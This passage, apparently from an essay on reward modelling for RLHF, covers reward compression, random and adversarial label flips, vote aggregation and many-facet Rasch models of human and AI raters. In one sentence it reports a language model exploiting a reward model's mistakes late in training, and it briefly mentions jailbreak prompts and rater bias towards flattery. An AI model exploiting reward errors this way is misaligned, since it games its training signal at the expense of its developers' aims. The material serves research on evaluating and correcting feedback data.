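Compression can also slow training by reducing the variance of the rewards for answers sampled from the language model being trained. This variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled answers, so halving every score cuts it to a quarter. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance to a quarter raises that minimum time by about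 59%, and cutting it to a thousandth raises it tenfold.

Answers that the language model hardly ever writes contribute almost nothing to the variance of the reward. So the language model could learn very little from a reward model that ranks every possible answer correctly, if it gives all the likely answers nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong but gives one good answer a much higher reward.

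Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of compression. They treated an existing reward model as the truth, then made a copy that ranked everything identically but gave the answers scores that were closer together. After they put the rewards on a common scale, the variance was 0.111 for the copy and 0.256 for the original. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, but their variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. When the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with less accurate reward models.

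The less accurate reward models had an advantage mainly early in training. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall, because the language model exploited their mistakes. The copy's fault would also have been harmless if the developers had only sampled several answers and kept the best, since that depends only on how the answers are ranked.

### Random errors

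If an answer should win with probability P, and raters flip their pick with probability e, it wins either because it deserved to and nobody flipped the pick, or because it deserved to lose and somebody did:

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this model of error. It pulls every win rate towards 50%, multiplying its distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. The better answer therefore stays ahead as long as e is below one half. (The evaluator who tossed a coin one time in ten had a flip rate of 5%, because half the tosses came out right.)

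| Flip rate | Wins when the true gap is 1 logit | Wins when the true gap is 6 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 68% | 90% |
| 30% | 59% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 45% | 40% |

When random errors flip some of the raters' picks, more data makes the order of the answers clearer, but the gaps between their scores stay too small unless the reward model accounts for the flips. With a flip rate of 10%, no answer can win more than 90% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 logits under the Bradley-Terry formula. Random error therefore compresses the scale unevenly, shrinking large gaps the most. If raters compare A, B and C equally often and flip 10% of their picks, training leads to 61.1% A, 30.6% B and 8.3% C.

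The guarantee about order requires the flip rate to be below one half on every pair, not just on average. Suppose raters flip 5% of their picks on most pairs, but 60% on the one pair in ten where the worse answer is a confident, well-written falsehood. The average flip rate is only 10.5%, but on those pairs an answer that should win 73% of the time wins 45%, and more data makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. These errors favour a particular kind of output, so they are an output-specific bias, though a developer who looked only at the average would probably call them noise.

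### Reward models with too few weights

A reward model that can't give every output its own score may go wrong at a much lower flip rate. Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of its points for accuracy and tone, with each point worth one logit. Answer C has no points, B has 6 for accuracy, and A has 6 for accuracy and 1 for tone. Raters compare the three pairs equally often and flip 10% of their picks on each pair.

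The best-fitting scores put A 0.65 above B and B 1.90 above C, but the true gaps are 1 and 6. If the reward model has just one weight for accuracy and one for tone, those weights will be 0.65 per point of tone and 0.32 per point of accuracy. It will score an answer with one extra point for tone above an answer with one and a half extra points for accuracy, even though the flips were not biased towards either quality. A reward model that allowed for the right flip rate, as Christiano and colleagues tried to do in 2017, would avoid this mistake.

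Limited reward models can rank outputs in the wrong order even when raters make no mistakes. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one evaluator and three outputs, to which I have added numbers. Each output has two features, and the evaluator gives the first a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1.

| Output | First feature | Second feature | Evaluator's score |
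|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The reward model also has two weights, but their squares must add up to 1. Since a differs from the other two almost entirely in the first feature, training reduces the loss most by putting nearly all the weight on that feature. That places c below b, although the evaluator always prefers c to b. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget that goes mostly to the pairs that differ most.

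Contradictory labels can have a similar effect without any explicit limit, because a large gap increases the loss on labels that contradict it. In Hollender and Kraiczy's work, the contradictions come from evaluators who disagree, but random flips also produce them.

### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues change the DPO loss so that random flips cancel on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded pick − e × loss for the opposite pick] / (1 − 2e)

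To see why this works, let L be the loss for the true pick and M the loss for its opposite. The record is right with probability 1 − e, in which case the bracket equals (1 − e)L − eM. The record is wrong with probability e, in which case the bracket equals (1 − e)M − eL. In the average over both cases, the M terms cancel and the L terms add up to (1 − 2e)L, so dividing by 1 − 2e leaves L. The same correction works for training a separate reward model.

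The correction makes training more sensitive to chance. According to their bounds, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, where e is the flip rate. That is about 1.6 times as much at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times at 40%.

It also requires a value for e. The theory assumes that the developer knows it, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. In effect, the correction solves the flip formula for P, so an observed win rate W becomes (W − e)/(1 − 2e). If an answer wins 68.5% of the time and the true flip rate is 10%, the right value recovers 73.1%. A guess of 20% gives 80.8%, which overstates a gap of 1 logit as 1.4. Any guess below one half keeps the order of the pair, but if the pair is very one-sided, a guess that is too high implies a probability above 100%. The loss then keeps falling without limit as the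 gap grows.

Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds some of the loss for the opposite pick instead of subtracting it. This may stop a model from becoming overconfident, but it lowers the 68.5% further, to 64.8%.

No single value of e can correct for flips concentrated on certain pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that a correction based on independent random flips did well against random flips but lost its advantage when an attacker chose which pairs to flip. Even for random flips, published comparisons can overstate how well these methods work. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for instance, gave both the robust correction and label smoothing the true flip rate, which a developer with real raters wouldn't know.

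### Adding up scores from several raters

Developers can reduce random error by having several raters score every answer and adding up the scores. A rater's severity doesn't affect which answer gets the highest total, but how widely she spreads her scores can. Suppose one rater gives answer X a 7 and answer Y a 5, while another gives X a 5 and Y a 6. X wins by 12 to 11. If the second rater takes four points off both scores, X still wins, by 8 to 7. If she instead triples each score's distance from 5, her scores become 5 and 8, and Y wins by 13 to 12. She still prefers Y, but her preference now counts three times as much. Similarly, a rater who bunches her scores together has less influence on the result.

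This only works if everyone scores both answers. Otherwise severity matters again, as in constructed pairs.

Economists studied the same problem with people's welfare in place of raters' scores. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, asked which rules for combining individual scores into one ranking satisfy a few reasonable conditions. The ranking of two options should depend only on the scores for those two. If nobody scores X lower than Y and somebody scores it higher, X should rank higher. It shouldn't matter which person gave which scores. Adding a different constant to each person's scores, or multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive factor, shouldn't change the ranking. With at least three options, the only rule that meets all these conditions is to rank them by total score.

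If each person's scores can stretch by a different factor, the first two conditions allow only a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always decide. D'Aspremont and Gevers explain this result, building on work by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. Giving everyone the same zero point doesn't change it.

Developers can divide each rater's scores by that rater's own standard deviation. The theorem then no longer applies, because the ranking of X and Y depends on what else each rater scored, which violates the theorem's first condition. Dividing this way also treats all raters as having equally strong opinions, so a rater who really sees large differences loses influence along with one who exaggerates.

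An uneven distortion can change which answer has the higher total even if all the raters share it, as it did for the expert and the beginner. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that, under some further conditions, the rule whose choices stay the same under such distortions is leximin, which prefers the option whose lowest score is higher and breaks ties with the next lowest. Leximin would choose the plain answer, whose lowest score is 6, over the technical one, whose lowest score is 4, before and after the distortion. But the technical answer had the higher average, so leximin would make the wrong choice both times for a developer who cares about the average.

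### Adding up votes

Comparisons avoid the problem of stretched scales, since each rater gets one vote per pair however strongly they feel. But pooled votes can give surprising results. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each entry in the table below is the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | A | B | C | Total wins |
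|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each of B and C by 60 to 40. Yet a Bradley-Terry fit to all three pairs puts B first, 0.31 logits above A, and predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time. With equal starting probabilities and β at 1, the trained model gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. If the developer drops C from the data, the model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%.

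Nobody here is corrupted. Every rater is honest, careful and consistent, and the pooling alone puts B above A.

This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. B gains more from its unanimous victory over C than A gains from two narrow victories. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that Bradley-Terry training generally ranks outputs by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any output any score.

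The Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A falsely rank C above B, A gets 1.2 wins, C gets 1.0 and B gets 0.8. A then comes first, and the corrupted votes have put A and B in the order that most raters honestly prefer.

It also makes random errors more dangerous when their rate varies between pairs. A constant flip rate below one half moves every win rate toward one half by the same proportion, so the totals stay in order. But if A is worth 6, B 5.5 and C 3, and raters flip 40% of their picks only between A and C, A's total falls to 1.21 wins while B's stays at 1.30. B then ranks first, even though no flip rate exceeds one half and A still beats both B and C more often than not.

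### Is the Borda winner wrong?

Putting B first may be the right decision. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% put A last. B has the higher average value if the majority only slightly prefer A and the minority strongly dislike it, but A has the higher average value if the majority love it and the minority hardly care. The votes are the same in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons. The Borda order matches the order of average values if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer and that variation meets a mild condition.

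They give an example where it doesn't match. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. The minority who need the information lose far more than the majority gain.

The hidden disagreement can also come from the instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both kinds preferred it 25.1% of the time. The harmlessness-only model was useless for judging helpfulness,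 so separating the data isn't a solution by itself. When they instead had a reward model estimate a range of possible values for each answer, and judged the answer by the low end of that range, the rate fell from 25.1% to 13.4% with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

Other researchers have applied voting theory to this problem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Three put blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that reward models with limited capacity do worse. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit can go against the majority, but it ranks X above Y if every rater prefers X. A linear reward model, which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, can fail to rank X higher even then.

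Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can also fail to meet this guarantee, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also prove that the guarantee holds for linear reward models in an idealized case, where the two outputs in each comparison always differ by the same amount and every direction of difference is equally common. Choosing the comparisons carefully might help, though the majority can still lose even in that case.

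Another option is Nash learning, which doesn't give each answer a single score. It uses the same kind of game as Christiano's early proposal, and in the 60-to-40 example it would choose A, which beats both alternatives. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the average value that each method achieves with the best achievable average. They let s be the gap in logits between the worst and best possible answers for a user. If s is large and the model can move any distance from its starting point, RLHF can achieve as little as about 1/s of the best average, while Nash learning guarantees about 2/s. If that distance is limited, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's worst case gets exponentially worse as s grows. These are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't show how much real users lose.

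Pooling can also create cycles in the group's preferences, even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

As Fang and colleagues point out, a Bradley-Terry reward model can only represent disagreement by shrinking the gap between two answers' scores. A vote of 60 to 40 gives a gap of 0.41 logits whether the raters firmly disagree, all slightly prefer the same answer, or all strongly prefer it but flip 40% of their picks. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know which rater made each pick and have several picks from each rater.

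## Statistical models of human raters

Exam boards have collected that kind of data for decades. They know who marked each essay, and each examiner marks many. To separate an essay's quality from its examiner's habits, they often use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's model of test answers. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) defines a facet as anything that systematically affects a score. Examples include the essay, the examiner and the marking criterion. AI developers can use the same model with outputs in place of essays.

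### The model term by term

If raters score outputs on several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, the model for one output, one criterion and one rater is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, so the left side is the log odds of a k rather than the next score down. Each output has a quality, each rater has a severity, and each criterion has a difficulty, since high marks may be harder to earn for accuracy than for clarity. Each step between two scores has its own threshold, because moving from "good" to "excellent" may be harder than moving from "fair" to "good". All four terms are in logits.

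Here is an output of quality 1 on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, with a criterion difficulty of 0 and thresholds of −1 and 1.

| Rater's severity | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.00 |

The harsher rater lowers this output's score by about 0.4 points. An output of quality 4 would lose less than 0.1 points, because almost any rater gives it a 2. Severity in this model is therefore a constant shift in logits, which changes the score less near the ends of the scale.

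A program fits the model by searching for the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make the recorded scores most probable. Adding one logit to every quality and every severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the program has to fix a zero point, usually by setting the average severity to zero. The model therefore measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters.

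Raters also have to overlap in what they score. If Ann and Ben score different batches of outputs and Ann's scores are lower, either Ann is harsher or her batch is worse, and more data of the same kind won't show which. If they both score some of the same outputs, the difference between their scores on those outputs reveals the difference in severity. The overlap can be indirect. Jin and Eckes, in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, arranged 25 simulated raters in a ring, so that raters 1 and 2 scored the first group of examinees, raters 2 and 3 the second, and so on. Each examinee had only two raters, but the ring connected every rater to every other.

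### From scores to comparisons

The Bradley-Terry formula follows from the Rasch model when one rater judges two outputs. In the simplest case, the rater passes or fails each output on one criterion. There is only one threshold, which can be counted as part of the difficulty, so the odds of a pass are

e^(quality − difficulty − severity)

Sometimes the rater passes both outputs or fails both, which gives no information about which is better. In the remaining cases, the rater passes exactly one. If the two judgments are otherwise independent,

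P(passes only A) / P(passes only B) = (odds of passing A) / (odds of passing B) = e^(quality of A − quality of B)

Difficulty and severity appear in both odds, so they cancel. Turning the ratio back into a probability gives the Bradley-Terry formula, where the gap d is the difference in quality.

Elliott and Buttery describe the same link for ordinary tests, where removing the test-takers' abilities from Rasch's model leaves the Bradley-Terry model for comparing the questions. *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity* works in reverse, deriving Rasch's model from the cases where exactly one of two people answers a question correctly.

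Severity does change how often a rater passes exactly one of two outputs. If A's quality is 1 and B's is 0, a rater with a severity of 0 passes exactly one of them 50% of the time. A rater with a severity of 3 does so only 15.5% of the time, because she usually fails both. When she does pass just one, it is A 73% of the time, the same as for the milder rater. A rater who has to pick the better output, rather than pass or fail each one, gives a preference for every pair.

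The result changes if the model includes a term for how a particular rater treats a particular output. Let b be the rater's extra severity towards an output, beyond her usual severity. Then

log odds that A wins = (quality of A − quality of B) − (b for A − b for B)

The b terms, which measure how harsh the rater is on each response, cancel only if they are equal. If A is better by 0.5 logits, a fair rater prefers it 62% of the time. If the rater is 0.8 logits harsher on A than on B, the gap becomes −0.3 and she prefers A only 43% of the time. A reward model trained on many of her comparisons would learn to score B higher.

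Extra severity towards a criterion cancels when a rater compares two outputs on that criterion. A rater who is unusually strict about accuracy, for example, is equally strict about the accuracy of both outputs. The term "differential severity" covers both this and severity that depends on the output, but only the latter can reverse the result of a direct comparison.

The derivation assumes that the rater judges each output separately. Someone who sees two outputs side by side may notice different things, so the shared formula doesn't prove that people's comparisons match their scores.

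### How much trained examiners differ

In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes (2005) fitted the model to a German-language test that foreign students take to enter university. Two raters independently scored each performance. The raters were experienced teachers who were trained, licensed and regularly monitored, but they still varied greatly in severity.

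| | Writing | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Examinees | 1,359 | 1,348 |
| Raters | 29 | 31 |
| Gap between the harshest and most lenient rater | 4.26 logits | 2.85 logits |
| Examinees whose level changed after adjustment | 13.5% | 17.1% |

The gap in rater severity for writing was about a third of the range of examinees' ability. To adjust for it, Eckes calculated the score each examinee would have received from a rater with a severity of zero.

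| Examinee | Severities of the two raters | Average score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 813 | 2.17 and 0.26 | 4.33 | 4.65 |
| 504 | −1.67 and −2.08 | 4.50 | 4.03 |

The raw averages put examinee 504 at the top level and examinee 813 one level below, but the adjusted scores swap them. Anyone building training pairs from the raw averages would have labelled the worse essay as better, even though the raters' severity alone could explain the reversal.

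Nobody had a true score to compare with the adjusted ones, so the percentages show how much the adjustment matters rather than how often it is right. They also depend on how many examinees were near the boundary between two levels.

Eckes cites a meta-analysis of 79 studies in which raters' overall severity and their reactions to particular people accounted for 37% of the variance in ratings. For qualities that raters had to infer, such as general achievement, the figure was 49%. Both figures combine severity, which cancels when a rater compares two items directly, with reactions to particular people, which don't cancel, so they don't show how much of the variance would affect an AI trained on comparisons.

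### Inconsistent raters and raters who avoid the extremes

Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, analysts can calculate residuals, the differences between the actual scores and the scores the model predicts. A common measure of a rater's consistency is infit, a weighted average of the squared residuals, scaled so that 1 means as much random variation as the model predicts. Infit should be well above 1 for a careless rater and below 1 for an unusually predictable one.

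Using cautious limits of 0.7 and 1.3, Eckes found that about a quarter of the writing raters were too predictable and none were too erratic. Only one speaking rater was too erratic. Raters can therefore differ greatly in severity even when they apply their own standards steadily, as these raters mostly did.

A low infit is ambiguous, though, because it may come from central tendency (avoiding the ends of the scale) or from a halo effect (scoring different criteria too similarly). Eckes mentioned both possibilities for his predictable raters.

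The thresholds give better evidence of central tendency. Analysts can estimate a separate set for each rater, and a rater whose thresholds are far apart gives middle scores to outputs of widely varying quality. In the following example, two equally severe raters score output A, of quality 1, and output B, of quality 0, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | Thresholds at −1 and 1 | Thresholds at −3 and 3 |
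|---|---|---|
| Average lead of A | 0.41 points | 0.10 points |
| Both outputs get the same score | 38% | 79% |
| A wins when the scores differ | 76% | 74% |

The second rater's habit removes three quarters of A's average lead, and most of her pairs end in ties. Yet when her scores do differ, A wins almost as often as before. Developers who train on the size of the lead would get a much weaker signal from her, while those who only use the winner would mainly lose data. If she compared the outputs directly, this model implies that her central tendency would have no effect at all, because thresholds apply only to scores. (A rater who can't see much difference between the outputs has another problem, which direct comparison wouldn't solve.)

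Infit can be seriously misleading about central tendency. Jin and Eckes simulated 25 raters, whose true central tendency they knew, scoring 1,000 examinees on four criteria. They varied how much the criteria differed in difficulty and calculated the correlation between each measure and the raters' true central tendency. A correlation near 1 or −1 means the measure worked well.

| Difficulties of the criteria | Infit | Spread of the rater's thresholds | Correlation of residuals with expected scores |
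|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −0.71 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | −0.04 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.98 |

When the criteria are similarly difficult, a rater who gives mostly middle scores is predictable, so her infit is low. When some criteria are much harder than others, the model predicts low scores on the hard ones and high scores on the easy ones. Her middle scores are far from both predictions, so her infit is high. The average infit of the rater with the strongest central tendency rose from 0.90 to 1.45 without any change in her behaviour. A developer looking for low infits would have missed her and might have flagged raters who overused the extremes.

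The last column works because a rater who avoids the extremes scores good performances lower than expected and poor ones higher. Even the plain standard deviation of a rater's scores did well in the simulation, with correlations from −0.93 to −0.96. The standard deviation is less reliable when raters score different mixtures of good and bad work.

Jin and Eckes generated the data for these results with a Rasch-type model, which probably favours measures based on such models. They also reanalysed the German speaking test, in which the same raters used a four-category scale for some tasks and a three-category scale for others. The spread of a rater's thresholds on one scale correlated 0.57 with the spread on the other, while infit on the two scales correlated only 0.09. Central tendency therefore seems to be at least partly a stable habit, and infit seems to be a poor way to detect it.

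To correct scores for the habit, Jin and Eckes recommend a model that multiplies the thresholds by a separate number for each rater. In their earlier study, adding this number changed examinees' ranks by an average of about five places in writing and three in speaking. The estimates still correlated highly with those from the model that allowed only for severity, so most of the changes were presumably between people of similar ability.

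### Halo and differential severity

A halo effect that evens out a rater's scores across criteria makes her look lenient on the hard criteria and harsh on the easy ones, compared with other raters. Analysts can look for this pattern by adding a term to the model for each combination of rater and criterion.

The more dangerous kind of halo occurs when a polished style leads a rater to raise all of an output's marks. It is harder to detect because a better output would also earn higher marks on every criterion. If only one rater scored the output, the model's estimate of its quality will include the halo. A second rater's marks would at least show a disagreement, unless the same style impresses both raters.

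Eckes tested for two kinds of differential severity in the writing test and found significant differences in 38% of rater-criterion combinations, but in only 3.6% of rater-examinee combinations. At first sight this is good news for anyone training on comparisons, because differences in a rater's severity between criteria cancel in direct pairs, and differences between examinees, which don't cancel, were rare.

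But the test for bias toward individual examinees was the less sensitive of the two, because it had only three scores for each pairing of rater and examinee, compared with about 90 for each pairing of rater and criterion. The average standard error of an examinee's estimated ability was 0.83 logits, usually from six scores, so with three scores it would be roughly 1.2. A bias would therefore have to reach about 2.3 logits to be flagged. The 0.8-logit bias in the earlier example, which was enough to reverse a preference, would usually be missed. Chance alone would flag nearly 5% of pairings by this standard, so the 3.6% result is not evidence for or against such biases.

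Looking for bias towards a group of outputs is more practical, because each rater has scored many members of the group. Khamboonruang (2023), in *Detecting Differential Rater Severity in a High-Stakes EFL Classroom Writing Assessment*, studied three teachers in Thailand who marked essays by 42 students from their own and each other's classes. Two of the teachers favoured their own students, even though all three had infits between 0.97 and 1.03, very close to the ideal value of 1.

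| | Towards own class | Towards the other teacher's class |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 0.79 logits more lenient | 0.79 logits more severe |
| Third teacher | 0.51 logits more lenient | 0.59 logits more severe |

The first teacher's bias totals 1.58 logits when he compares an essay from his own class with one from the third teacher's class. If the other class's essay is better by one logit, a fair rater would prefer it 73% of the time, but the first teacher would prefer it only 36% of the time by this estimate. The second teacher, who was the most experienced and most severe, showed no significant bias towards any class. Her severity would do less harm in direct comparisons than the other two teachers' favouritism.

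The study was small, and its estimates of the two biases aren't independent. The estimates of the students' ability came from the same three teachers, so if one teacher is too generous to a class, another who marks it fairly will look harsh. The first and third teachers disagreed about each other's students, but the figures don't show how much each contributed to the disagreement.

### Raters judging whether a chatbot is safe

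Similar differences appear among people who judge AI outputs. DICES is a public dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the part with 350 conversations, all 123 raters judged every conversation. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues randomly sampled five raters and 100 conversations. The raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about harms such as bias and misinformation.

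The five raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits. Severe here means slow to report harm, so the most severe rater was the most forgiving of the chatbot. For the same conversation and question, the least severe rater had about 12 times the most severe rater's odds of choosing "unsure" over "no", or "yes" over "unsure". All five had infits between 0.89 and 1.16. The sample included only five of the 123 raters, so the range across the full group is probably wider.

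Differences in rater severity shouldn't much affect which conversations look worst, because all five raters judged every conversation. The raters' disagreement about the order is a more serious problem for training. For each pair of raters, the average correlation between their answers was between 0.23 and 0.37. Adding a constant to one rater's scores doesn't change a correlation, so such a shift can't explain these low figures. Some of the disagreement may arise because raters rarely reported harm, which leaves little variation to correlate.

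Two of the raters' scores correlated at 0.79 on whether the chatbot had expressed a political affiliation, but at −0.17 on whether it had broken policy guidelines. A single severity figure for each rater can't show such differences. The model also assumes that all six questions measure a single quality, and Niu and colleagues found that they didn't. They caution that the disagreement may reflect real differences in what people consider harmful. If so, a developer who averages it away as error is deciding whose view counts.

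The thresholds also revealed a fault in the questionnaire. "Unsure" was never the most likely answer, however harmful the conversation was, so the three-point scale worked more like a choice between yes and no. Measures of agreement can miss disordered thresholds like these. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found them even on questions where AI raters agreed closely.

### Can severity change which AI system looks best?

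Developers also use ratings to choose between systems. If one rater takes two points off everything and the other raters are fair, every system's average falls by the same amount as long as the harsh rater scores the same share of each system's outputs. When that rater scores a larger share of one system's outputs, that system's average falls further, which biases the comparison against it.

| System | True average | Share scored by the harsh rater | Recorded average |
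|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.0 | 80% | 4.4 |
| Y | 5.5 | 20% | 5.1 |

X is better by 0.5 points but appears worse by 0.7, because the harsh rater scored a larger share of X's outputs than of the other system's. The difference is 60 percentage points, which lowers X's score by an extra 1.2 points. Fitting a many-facet model could correct this if the raters scored some of the same outputs.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, argue that something like this happened in a dataset from OpenAI's early work on human feedback. The dataset contains 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 trained raters. The summaries came from 19 summarizers: 17 versions of AI models, the human writers of reference summaries, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters scored coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality from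 1 to 7. When two raters scored the same summary, their agreement was poor to moderate, with weighted kappas (which correct for chance agreement) between 0.31 and 0.50.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a Rasch model for each summarizer, giving each rater a severity and a separate set of thresholds. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also strongly favoured the middle of the scale.

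The adjustment changed the order of the systems. Among the AI systems, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, had the highest raw average, followed by a model trained on example news summaries and a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback. After the adjustment, the 6.7-billion-parameter model and a smaller one also trained with human feedback ranked above all the other AI systems and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish concluded that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters had scored them. If so, a developer relying on raw scores would have picked the wrong system.

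The new order is weak evidence for this because it comes from 19 separate fits. Each fit sets its own zero point, usually by fixing the average rater severity at zero, which removes the information needed to compare systems. Suppose X and Y both have a true quality of 0. X's two raters have severities of 1 and 2, and Y's have severities of −1 and 0. Separate fits estimate the severities of both pairs as −0.5 and 0.5. Each pair's average severity goes into the quality estimate instead, which becomes −1.5 for X and 0.5 for Y. Y therefore appears two logits better, even though each fit has adjusted for differences among that system's raters.

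The other common choice, setting the average quality to zero in each fit, would be no better, because every system would then have the same average. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no step that puts the 19 fits on one scale. Before Sachdeva and Boudol compared two separately fitted scales, they shifted one so that one question had the same difficulty on both.

Another reason for doubt is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A similar mixture of raters should therefore have scored each system, in which case severity can hardly have changed the raw order. If the mixtures did differ, separate fits wouldn't have removed the difference. An intermediate statistical model with no rater terms had already moved the 6.7-billion-parameter model from third place to second among the AI systems, and that change can't have come from correcting for severity.

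Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a single model that included the summarizer as another facet, but it "was not estimable due to identification issues." This is probably because each summary came from only one summarizer, so adding a logit to a summarizer's term and subtracting one from the quality of each of its summaries would leave every probability unchanged. They could instead have fitted all the summaries together without a summarizer term, then averaged the quality estimates for each summarizer. Since raters scored summaries from many summarizers, one set of rater severities would have applied to all of them. Until someone does this, we don't know whether the raw order is wrong. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept.

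### A bias that every rater shares

Even a single, well-connected fit can't detect a bias that all the raters share. If every rater adds one logit for flattery, the recorded scores are the same as if flattering outputs were one logit better, so the fit attributes the extra logit to quality. Adding raters would only make this wrong estimate more precise, and their agreement would make it look reliable.

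If raters share a bias to different degrees, the fit can make the least biased rater look like the most biased. The example below illustrates this for a flattering output with a true quality of 0, assuming the interaction terms average zero.

| Rater | True bias towards flattery | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The output's estimated quality would be 1.0, the average of the three biases. The first rater appears harsh on flattery, although she is the least biased. If the developer dropped her for disagreeing with the others, the estimate would rise to 1.25.

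This is a risk whenever analysts use a rating model to decide whom to exclude. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), for example, describes using fit statistics and other quality indicators to remove raters of social media comments. That is sensible when the poorly fitting raters are careless, but fit statistics alone can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one who disagrees with everyone else.

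Finding a shared bias takes information from outside the ratings. A developer could include outputs with known errors, or pairs that differ only in how much they flatter the user. In the German test, women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in writing and 0.20 higher in speaking. They may have written and spoken better German, or the raters as a group may have favoured them. Eckes had to rely on earlier research to judge whether the raters were biased.

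Eckes concluded that the raters weren't biased as a group, because a large meta-analysis had found a slight female advantage in verbal ability. But that advantage was larger in speech (0.33 standard deviations) than in essay writing (0.09), while on the German test it was larger in writing. The examinees' full names were on the essays and recordings at the time. The comparison with the meta-analysis is too rough to show whether the raters favoured women's essays.

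## The same models applied to AI judges

For a few hundred dollars, a researcher can have twelve AI judges score a thousand essays three times each, which would be impractical for an exam board using human examiners. When every judge scores every output, each judge's average score shows how harsh it is, without a statistical model to adjust for missing scores. Repeated scoring also separates a judge's random errors, which change from one attempt to the next, from the errors it makes every time on a particular output.

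Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran an audit of this kind and preregistered it, which means fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. It covered 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with human scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, and two trained raters had scored each of them. The twelve judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and each scored every essay at least three times. (Only eleven scored the English essays, because the provider withdrew one model partway through.)

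### Severity and order

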